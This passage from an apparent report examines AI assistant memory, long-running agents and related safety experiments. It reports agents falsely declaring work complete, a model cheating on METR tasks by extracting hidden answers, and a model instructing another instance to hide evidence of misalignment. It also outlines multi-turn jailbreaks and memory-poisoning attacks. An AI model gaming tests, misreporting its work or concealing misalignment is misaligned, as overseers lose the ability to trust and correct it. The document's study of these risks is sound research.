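Memory kept in plain files is much easier to inspect because programmers already have version control, which records every change. A programmer can see when the agent added a line, compare the versions, and restore the old one. ChatGPT's memory summary is less useful for inspection, since OpenAI warns that it may omit details. Claude's consumer memory has moved closer to plain files, with a complete list of short files that the user can edit. It still lacks a full audit trail for businesses because Anthropic does not log individual members' edits.

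An open file shows what the system has stored, but not whether it affected a particular answer. Consumer products do somewhat better. ChatGPT can list the chats, files or emails that contributed to a reply, and Claude links to the old conversations it consulted. But OpenAI acknowledges that the sources ChatGPT lists may not show every factor, and Google warns that Gemini sometimes displays its "Your saved info" label by mistake.

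### What memory gains in use

OpenAI illustrates the benefit of memory with an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the photographer to check which parts work together. With memory, it recommends a trigger compatible with the exact camera, housing and flashes mentioned in earlier chats. The second answer is more useful, although the photographer could have got it by adding one line about the equipment to the question.

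OpenAI also measured how its memory systems compared on three kinds of task. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results:

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

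The first test uses questions that require a fact from the user's history, such as which camera they own. The second checks whether responses follow the user's preferences, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. In the third, the right answer depends on how much time has passed. The gains are large, and the gain on the third fits OpenAI's emphasis on revising old notes. But the 2026 system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests, so it is not reliable enough to keep an allergen out of someone's meals.

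These tests compare OpenAI's memory systems with one another, but not with the simplest alternative, which is to give the model the relevant conversations in full. *LongMemEval* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in a pilot study with 97 questions about short histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o answered about 92 per cent correctly when it received the whole text. ChatGPT, using the same model but relying on its memory feature, answered about 58 per cent correctly. The feature was then the old list of saved memories, so the gap may well be smaller now, but it shows how much a system can lose by deciding in advance what to keep.

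A stronger memory system also did worse than giving the model the full text. In *Mem0* (2025), Chhikara and colleagues tested their own software on long conversations of about 26,000 tokens each, and another model judged the answers. Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation, merges them with those already stored and retrieves a few for each question. It scored about 67 per cent, and a version that also recorded relationships between facts scored about 68. The model scored about 73 per cent when given the whole conversation.

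Mem0 was cheaper to run and answered much faster than a model given the full conversation. It sent the model about 1,800 tokens of memory for each question, roughly a fifteenth of the full conversation. Whether that justifies scoring five or six percentage points lower depends on the task. For example, an occasional miss does little harm when a shop assistant is recommending shoes.

These results are consistent with a weakness in the earlier MemGPT test, which did not include resending the transcript. They also fit the "baseline-beats-memory finding" that Ding and colleagues include in their survey, alongside a discussion of how initially helpful adaptation can become harmful. A memory system is useful mainly when the history is too long or too expensive to resend. Someone who exchanges 3,000 tokens a day with an assistant would take about eleven months to fill a million-token context window,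 though recall would suffer well before then.

For a handful of lasting facts, such as a cashew allergy, a still simpler method may be enough. Users can write these facts in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which since July 2026 have had room for 5,000 characters for paying users. No model has to decide whether a fact is worth keeping, and no background process rewrites it. However, the user has to think to write it down, which automatic memory is meant to make unnecessary.

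### Text in the prompt or changes in the weights

None of the memory features described so far changes the model's weights. Because the memory is text, people can move it from one company's assistant to another's. Anthropic lets them do this by asking the old assistant for everything it has stored about them and importing the answer.

Learning in the weights would work differently. After a conversation with Nadia, the provider would adjust the weights so that the model became more likely to give answers that suit her. If θ stands for the original weights and L measures how badly the model predicts the desired answers, one small training step gives

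θ′ = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where ∇L points in the direction that increases L fastest and η sets the size of the step. The model could then take account of the allergy even if the prompt contained nothing about it. Researchers call the repeated use of such updates continual learning.

The first difficulty is storage. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so private copies for a million users would take up 200 million gigabytes. Engineers can instead train a small set of extra weights for each user. If this set is a thousandth of the model's size, it still takes up 200 megabytes per user, compared with a few kilobytes for a page of notes. The provider also has to load the right extra weights for each request.

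Updating one shared model would avoid the storage problem but could reveal one user's information to others. Either way, training on new material can damage abilities the model already had. Ding and colleagues discuss this as a tension between plasticity, the ability to learn, and stability, the ability to retain what has been learned.

Corrections would also be harder, because the provider would have to retrain the model and test whether the old association was gone. Safety testing would be harder too, because each user's model would differ slightly from the one the provider evaluated before release.

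As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe their assistants' memory as information that the product saves and reuses later. None of them describes updating the weights for an individual user. Such a product could still exist, but a company that could do this for millions of customers would have good reason to advertise it. Individual learning in the major assistants therefore probably still takes place outside the weights.

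Conversations can eventually affect the weights through training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the setting that allows this on. Google also uses chats to develop its models, with exceptions such as temporary chats. Nadia's allergy might then be one of a vast number of training examples for a later model that everyone uses. That model would be unlikely to associate the allergy with her account, and would still need a note to suggest the right curry.

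This arrangement preserves part of what Drexler wanted, because the developer still does the training that changes the weights. But an assistant with memory also changes between releases, separately for each user, as its notes accumulate. The developer can test the software that writes the notes, but it cannot test the model with every set of notes its users will produce.

Some research systems keep memory in forms that are neither readable text nor changed weights. Lin and colleagues describe one, MemT-1.0, that stores experience in a matrix of numbers and updates it as new information arrives, while the trained weights stay fixed. Another system converts a user's profile into key-value data, the kind that providers cache, and reuses it across requests. Saved data like this may carry information that the visible text does not. In an experiment with cached reasoning, reusing the saved state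 could lead to a different decision than recomputing it from the same words, because the saved state kept traces of its original context that a reader of the text could not see.

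## Agent sessions that run for hours or days, 2025–2026

A consumer assistant keeps notes in case the user returns, but an agent on a long job needs them because the job does not fit in one context window. Each file it opens and each test it runs adds text to the window. Anthropic tells developers that an agent in a loop generates "more and more data", which they have to keep refining to fit the limited space. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* still described steady progress across several windows as an open problem.

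### Working past the context window

The simplest method is to remove text the agent no longer needs. If an agent read five files twenty minutes ago, their full text is still in the context window. According to the web-data company Zyte, this slows the agent, costs money and weakens its reasoning. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* calls the removal of old tool results and old reasoning "context editing". The agent loses little as long as the files still exist, because it can open them again.

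Compaction goes further. The model summarises the session so far, and software replaces the history with the summary so that work can continue. Suppose the window holds C tokens, compaction starts when a fraction f of it is full, standing instructions take up b tokens and the summary takes up s. Each compaction then leaves room for

fC − b − s

new tokens before the next one. With a window of 200,000 tokens, a threshold of 80 per cent, and 10,000 tokens each for the instructions and the summary, that is 140,000 tokens. A job that produces ten million tokens would need about 70 compactions.

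Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a detail from the first hour has to survive all 70. If each compaction had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping any given detail, about half of them would remain at the end. In practice the losses are probably uneven. A model that keeps the main goal once is likely to keep it again, while a detail that looked minor early on may be lost and turn out to matter later. A searchable store of the original messages, like MemGPT's, can limit the loss.

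An agent can instead write its progress to a file and stop, and a new session can then read the file and continue the work. Zyte suggests writing the file when the context window is about 80 per cent full. This resembles compaction, but a person can read and correct the file, and it may remain after the job ends.

Anthropic's design for coding agents relies on handoffs between sessions. ZhiKe AI's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive* describes an initialisation agent that runs once to create a start-up script, a progress file and a first commit in Git, a program that records versions of files. In every later session, a coding agent works on a single feature. Another summary of Anthropic's article, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the common failures this design addresses. Some agents attempted everything at once and ran out of room halfway,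 leaving broken code and no notes. Others saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the project finished, or marked features as complete without testing them properly.

Agents can also delegate to helpers that start with a clean context. A helper might read forty web pages and return one paragraph, and only that paragraph enters the main agent's context window. Anthropic reports that helpers improved Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, by 2.8 per cent over the best single-agent runs. But the main agent writes the helper's instructions, so it can pass on its own mistakes, and it may never see the pages the helper read.

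An agent's job can continue while no model call is in progress. For example, an agent can start a six-hour test and end its turn, and software will call the model again when the test finishes.

Saved checkpoints let an agent or a person return to an earlier point. Git provides a partial checkpoint, since going back to an old commit restores the project's files but does not restore the context window or unsend an email. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in handling stored state.

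### A booking site in three windows

Suppose a tennis club asks an agent to build a website where members can book courts and receive email reminders. The club gives the agent the password to its email service, on the condition that it asks before emailing real members. A hypothetical agent that borrows from Anthropic's design might work like this:

1. In the first window, the agent writes a list of features, a start-up script and a progress file. It tries one software library for handling dates, finds that bookings are an hour out when the clocks change, and switches to another. The progress file records which library it now uses but not why. The session ends.
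2. A fresh session reads the progress file and the feature list. It builds the booking page, starts a test server in the background, checks the page in a browser and commits the code. It then begins the reminders, and one test keeps failing. After three attempted fixes the window is 80 per cent full, and the software compacts the session.
3. The third window starts with a summary: booking works, reminders are half written and one test fails. The agent runs the test again to recover the error message and repeats a fix that had already failed. It then notices that the first date library has a convenient function for reminders and reinstalls it, which brings back the clock error.

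| | After the handoff | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Code, commits and feature list | Kept | Kept |
| Email password in a settings file | Kept | Kept |
| Test server | Not yet started | Still running |
| Reason for changing the date library | Lost | Still lost |
| Attempted fixes | Not yet made | Lost |
| Condition on emailing members | Lost unless the notes or instructions repeat it | Lost unless the summary or instructions repeat it |

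The last row matters most for safety. Files and passwords persist until someone removes them, but reasons and restrictions reach the next window only if someone writes them down. In the third window, the agent still has the password but not the condition, so it might test the reminders by emailing the entire club. The developer could put the condition in the standing instructions that every window receives. A stronger safeguard would be an email service that blocks every send until a person approves it, because this works even if the agent has lost the instruction.

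The job ends when both features pass their tests and the club accepts the site. The agent can propose that it has finished, but someone else should decide, because agents often declare success too early. The password and the test server remain until somebody removes them.

### How long agents run

InfoQ (2026) reports that an Anthropic setup with three agents, which separates building from evaluation, goes through five to fifteen rounds per run and sometimes takes up to four hours of wall-clock time.

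Users have reported much longer runs on OpenAI's developer forum. *Is this a world record?* (2026) describes a user leaving GPT-5.5 to work on a large codebase overnight for almost 24 hours, after which it estimated that the task was 65 to 70 per cent complete. *57-hour GPT/Agent run helped solve a QUIC + Opus audio coordination algorithm* (2026) reports a run of 57 hours and 31 minutes on a real-time audio problem. These cases show that such long runs are possible, but they may not be typical because people tend to post unusual results.

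Running time is a poor guide to how much an agent gets done, since it can include waiting for tests and repeating failed attempts. It also doesn't show how many agents are running. OpenAI's researchers often use several sessions at once, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports computing costs of up to $23,000 a day.

### How long the tasks would take a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task in a day that would take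 a person 40 hours.

To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If β were 1, the model would reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks a quarter as long, so a 40-hour horizon would mean an 80 per cent horizon of 10 hours.

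METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent's success on such tasks therefore depends partly on whether its notes preserve earlier attempts.

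METR's older set of tasks became too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the second figure literally. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

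| Model | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of the GPT-5.6 Sol figures robust and warned that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles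 roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than those that take 2. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

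Models also do worse when software cannot check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Results from everyday work are lower than the benchmark suggests. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But after OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) appeared in November, Udinmwen reported that agents completed without help only 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two reports are compatible, because the September paper said only that the system could do some of the tasks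 that take days.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on METR's work are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability, and 41 times Google's. The comparison converts general capability scores into time horizons, which may account for some of the gap. It is still plausible that METR-based estimates are higher, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten knowledge.

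### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. One asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down when the motion starts smoothly. After about 88 hours, the model's agents had proved that the equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

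OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. An equal split among 10,000 agents would give each one 270 messages and about 13 million tokens, thirteen times what a million-token context window can hold.

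The goal was very narrow. The official problem has four versions, two requiring a proof of smoothness and two a proof of breakdown, and OpenAI assigned them to separate groups. A successful answer would also be easy to recognise, since a computer can check a proof written in the language Lean. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on that step.

The limits on resources were much less clear, and OpenAI's account mentions no limit on time, tokens or money set in advance. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

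OpenAI also combined useful findings from different groups and put them into new prompts, so work that began from a new prompt could build on earlier results. During the run, it replaced the model with a further trained version, and the project continued from its accumulated results. A safety test of the original model would therefore not have covered the whole run.

The mathematical task ended with the checked proof, and OpenAI decided when to stop. The proof remains, and OpenAI kept the prompts, since it offered to show them to two mathematicians who had been working on a related problem. It has not said what happened to the agents' messages. If it used them to train a later model, the run would still influence that model through its weights.

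Earlier work may have influenced the run in the same way. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the mathematicians' unpublished work. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Clearing every agent's context would not remove such an influence.

### An assistant with no last task

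OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent with no single job to finish. People can run it on their own computers and message it through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. A program called the Gateway keeps running between model calls, and a workspace folder holds the agent's files. The configuration can include credentials, such as the token that lets OpenClaw operate a Telegram account.

The Gateway also starts model calls without a new request from the user. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a turn every 30 minutes by default (48 a day), or every hour with some Anthropic logins. Each turn runs in the agent's main session by default, with the earlier conversation in its context.

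The standard prompt for these turns tells the model to follow any notes set aside for the purpose, not to repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and to stay silent if nothing needs attention. It also tells the model to create or change recurring tasks with a scheduling tool. The model can therefore use one turn to schedule another for next month, without a person making a request in between.

OpenClaw's older guide, *Cron Jobs*, explains that the scheduler runs in the Gateway and stores jobs on disk, so they survive a restart. Incoming email can also start a turn. OpenClaw's *Automations* recommends a restricted reader for Gmail, which is sensible because anyone can send an email.

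OpenClaw limits how long each turn can run, but not the total running time, because another turn can always follow. A regular wake-up stops after at most ten minutes by default, while a turn that resumes work after a background command or a restart can last up to 48 hours.

The owner has to end the arrangement. Setting OpenClaw's wake-up interval to zero stops the regular wake-ups, but a background command can still trigger a turn when it finishes unless the owner changes another setting. OpenClaw also keeps the notes for the wake-ups in case the owner turns them back on. Files and credentials stay on the computer until someone deletes them, and deleting a local copy of a token may not cancel the access it gives.

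An owner can make OpenClaw much more episodic by setting it to start a fresh session, without the conversation history, at each wake-up. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, offers a similar choice. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* distinguishes a recurring instruction, which continues the current conversation, from a scheduled job, which starts a new session each time. Even in a fresh session, the agent may read files that earlier sessions changed.

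### Is a long job still a bounded service?

There is a good case that a long agent session can meet Drexler's definition, which requires bounded results, resources and time but sets no maximum length. A builder who spends two years on a bridge and then leaves has still done a bounded job. If the tennis club gives its agent a fixed budget, access only to the project, and a workspace that software erases after delivery, the agent's notes help it finish one task and are then deleted, so the number of context windows it uses doesn't affect whether it meets the definition.

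Ding and colleagues classify agents by what they carry over rather than how long they run, so the tennis club's agent would count as more episodic than OpenClaw, which runs for a few seconds every half hour. A single long job may be easier to supervise than thousands of separate calls, because it can have one goal, one budget and one log.

But a budget gives little assurance if the agent can extend its own deadline or the operator adds resources whenever the results look promising. OpenAI could reasonably decide to put more agents on Navier–Stokes, but that decision made the run less bounded than its goal suggested.

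A bounded job can also become unsafe before it ends. After dozens of compactions, models have written much of the current prompt, and a reviewer has to check how that text got there. The risk includes deliberate concealment as well as honest mistakes. According to METR, incidents that OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. A model could put such an instruction in handoff notes as easily as a list of unfinished features.

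Long jobs are harder to test in advance, too. METR runs each of its tasks six times, about a thousand runs in total, but has still struggled to measure performance on tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours. Repeating an 88-hour run that costs millions of dollars would be impractical. Developers can test parts of a long job more cheaply, for example by checking whether a restriction given at the start still affects the agent's actions after 70 compactions.

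## What experiments show about safety when memory accumulates, 2024–2026

An agent may behave differently after months of storing memories of its work than it did on its first day. The medical office assistant that mixed up two patients was an invented case, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how often memories of ordinary work lead an agent to act unsafely when no attacker is involved.

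Counting unsafe replies over time doesn't show whether a longer memory is more dangerous than a short one. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated as the agent's memory filled, but they also accumulated when the same model had no memory, because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive as Enron approached its collapse. The agent with memory did worse than the one without.

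### Forty fixed messages and a growing memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test the same and changed only the agent's memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions from a stream of office work, froze the memory so the agent couldn't store anything new, and gave the agent 40 test messages. Then they started again with the first 400 interactions, and so on. They also gave each test message to the same model with an empty memory, the NullMemory baseline.

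A reply counted as a memory-induced violation if it met three conditions. A second language model, acting as judge, had to call the reply unsafe. The judge had to call the reply without memory safe. And the unsafe content had to match something the agent had retrieved. If U(x, ℓ) is 1 when message x produces such a violation after ℓ interactions, and 0 otherwise, the violation rate is

q(ℓ) = [U(x₁, ℓ) + … + U(x₄₀, ℓ)] / 40

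This is a direct test for carry-over.

Besides the Enron mail, the experiment used two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each. One was set in a medical practice and had 13 overlapping storylines, and the other was set in a university registrar's office where many students had similar names or circumstances. The eight memory designs included versions of MemGPT and of the memory stream from Smallville.

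On the invented streams, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 (12 to 20 of the 40 messages). The rate for a design that kept only recent text stayed roughly flat as the history grew, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but followed the same pattern. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the history, most of the rates that had risen with longer histories still rose, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

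Designs that retrieved summaries also tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. In one example, the agent had handled two emails about severance pay, one for £15,000 and the other for £25,000, and had summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure neither email supported. In another, the agent used an old postcode from memory although the current email thread had corrected it.

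The safest design therefore closely resembles truncation, the crude method that saved tokens in early chatbots. It is also the most likely to lose useful information, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off that designers should test before deployment.

### What the violation rates do not measure

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose the 40 messages from those on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run, so a rate of 0.4 does not mean that 40 per cent of a medical assistant's replies would be unsafe. This selection makes differences between designs easier to see, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. On randomly chosen messages, the rates started lower but also rose with memory.

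The judge also overreported violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had reported. The judge missed none that the annotator found, so the published rates are upper bounds. On the registrar's mail, the annotator confirmed fewer than three in ten of the reported violations. In one false alarm, a student asked about his graduation, the agent answered from the student's own records, and the judge called this a leak.

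Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every point on the curve equally, so they can't create a rising trend. That is plausible for most of the errors, but the false alarm about the student could only happen once his earlier emails were in memory, and they are more likely to be there as memory grows. The judge's errors may therefore explain some of the curve's slope as well as some of its height.

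### Clutter in a coding agent's memory

In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, on 20 routine jobs for software developers. They put fake credentials with known values in the agent's files. The agent could read the credentials for its work but was not supposed to reveal them. Software then searched its replies, the files it wrote and its logs for those values, so the experiment needed no judge.

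In each job, the agent followed a note it had saved earlier. The note stayed the same, and only the surrounding memory changed, from nothing to 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer work. In all seven combinations of model and platform tested, the agent exposed credentials more often as this unrelated memory grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10 per cent on OpenClaw but reached 30 per cent on SecLaw, so the software around a model matters too. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

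This result is more surprising than the one from the office, where memory supplied the information that leaked, because here the extra material was unrelated to the job and still made the agent less careful. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a longer memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Repeating it with 20,000 tokens about gardening in memory would help to do so, because that would dilute the instructions without making credentials seem routine.

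### A monitor that checks what the agent retrieved

In the office tests, memory can cause a leak only if the agent first retrieves the wrong material, so software can check what was retrieved before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a message with those in the retrieved memories. It caught 97.0 per cent of memory-induced violations on the medical mail and 98.4 per cent on the registrar's mail.

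It also raised many false alarms. Judging by the published scores, a little under half of its alarms on the medical mail were false, as were about 60 per cent of those on the registrar's. How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. The software can remove the suspicious memory, send the case for checking, or have the model answer without any memory. In the last case the assistant does without its memory for only one reply, which seems acceptable in a medical practice. A stateless call can thus serve as a fallback in a system that normally keeps state.

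### Memories that make a model agree with its user

Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory makes this worse. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and morals, they generated a conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken view. They later asked a model the question alone, with the full earlier conversation, or with the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from that conversation.

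The sycophancy rate here is the share of questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong in the user's favour once it had the added material. The results for GPT-5.2 follow.

| Material given with the question | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
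| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 47 tokens, which did far more damage than the whole conversation they came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, rising from 1.6 per cent with the conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0.

The likely cause is that the memory systems tend to save the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. Further tests fit this explanation. When the assistant in the original conversation argued with the user instead of supporting them, sycophancy with Mem0 hardly changed, from 43.7 to 42.1 per cent, but it fell to 6.9 per cent when the user admitted the mistake. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem, without making recall of facts worse, by including the assistant's side when extracting memories or by summarising the conversation instead of storing isolated statements.

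The wording that introduces the notes to the model also increased sycophancy, so extraction explains only part of the increase. Because the model followed the notes whether or not they were true, memory could help as readily as harm. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the user's stored view corrected between 72 and 87 per cent of the model's moral errors.

These conversations were artificial, and each centered on the point that the later question tested. Moral questions may also be a special case, since a model could wrongly treat a user's stored opinion as a preference it should respect. The effect on science and medicine was only two or three percentage points. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a short, tidy memory isn't necessarily safer than a long transcript.

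For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 American college students, who spent two weeks using a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without material from these conversations, and another model judged whether the advice favored the user too readily.

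A short memory profile of the user raised this kind of sycophancy by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's behaviour changed with the full conversation but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1's did not change significantly with either. Some of the increase did not depend on knowing the user, because Llama became 15 per cent more agreeable after an artificial conversation with no real user.

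The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can train a model to resist the influence of a general profile. But the newer GPT-5.2 did not resist in the other experiment, where the memory contained an opinion on the question being asked. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for unwanted uses of memory, separates stored beliefs of this kind from two other triggers: a user's sense of identity and a user's claim to be an expert. A model might resist one of these triggers but not the others.

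### Safeguards in long conversations

The history that builds up within a single conversation can also cause problems. OpenAI addressed this in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), a statement prompted by what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, so ChatGPT might give an answer it would normally block. Microsoft had reached a similar view of Bing two and a half years earlier and limited conversations to five turns. OpenAI instead set out to keep its safeguards reliable for longer.

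In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* announced an update that had reduced inadequate responses by 65 to 80 per cent. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also put the new model's reliability at over 95 per cent in longer, more challenging conversations. That is encouraging, but OpenAI selected the conversations, so the score doesn't measure how often the model fails among ChatGPT's users. The company has since worked on tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

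Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who, over 300 hours of conversation, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. This case cannot show that the length of the conversation caused his beliefs, because nobody knows what he would have believed after 300 short conversations. The controlled evidence on deliberate misuse is better. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reviews studies in which attackers spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking turns, so a filter that examines one message at a time can pass all of them. The attackers also learn from each refusal how to phrase the next attempt.

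Conversation history can also protect people. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates that look for signs of risk emerging gradually. A question about medicine doses may be innocent by itself but alarming after an hour of despairing messages. A chatbot that forgets everything after five turns might miss the connection, even though the reset also removes text that weakens its safeguards.

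### Planting false memories

In the experiments described so far, nobody tampered with the memory. Memory poisoning, the planting of memories that Park and colleagues warned about, grew out of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Gadgil and colleagues compare the two with old attacks on websites. An ordinary prompt injection resembles malicious code that arrives in a link and runs once, while a poisoned memory resembles code that stays on the site and runs for every visitor.

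Early experiments gave the attacker considerable access. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to an agent's memory or documents. Work in 2025 showed that an attacker could instead plant records by conversing with the agent over several turns. The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) had less access and could only tamper with a document that the user later gave to an assistant, without seeing the user's memory or taking part in any conversation.

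For such an attack to work, the assistant has to save a false memory about the user, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. A planted memory might make the assistant favour one brand of drink, or send a user's files to a stranger. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the first step with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. To test the later steps, they mixed the false memories with harmless ones in a store and began new conversations without the original document.

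The table gives the results for memories meant to change what an agent does with its tools, in later tasks on a related subject.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
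| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The 60 to 89 per cent in the last column is the rate at which models acted on a memory once it had been retrieved, according to the paper's abstract and results, although its introduction calls it a retrieval rate. When the subject was related, the software almost always retrieved the memory. In unrelated tasks, it did so only 13 to 18 per cent of the time, and the models acted on the memory in 6 to 17 per cent of those cases.

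Attacks that ran the whole chain, from document to harmful action, succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related tasks, depending on the model. Attacks meant to change only what an assistant says succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent. On unrelated subjects, the success rate never exceeded 5 per cent. A poisoned memory therefore causes most of its harm when it looks like useful background for the task, which is also when a user is least likely to notice it.

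Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about tool use, but when one was already in the store, the model acted on it 60 per cent of the time. A model can therefore act on false memories that it probably would not have saved itself, which matters if a user switches models, imports memories from another company's assistant, or lets several agents share a store.

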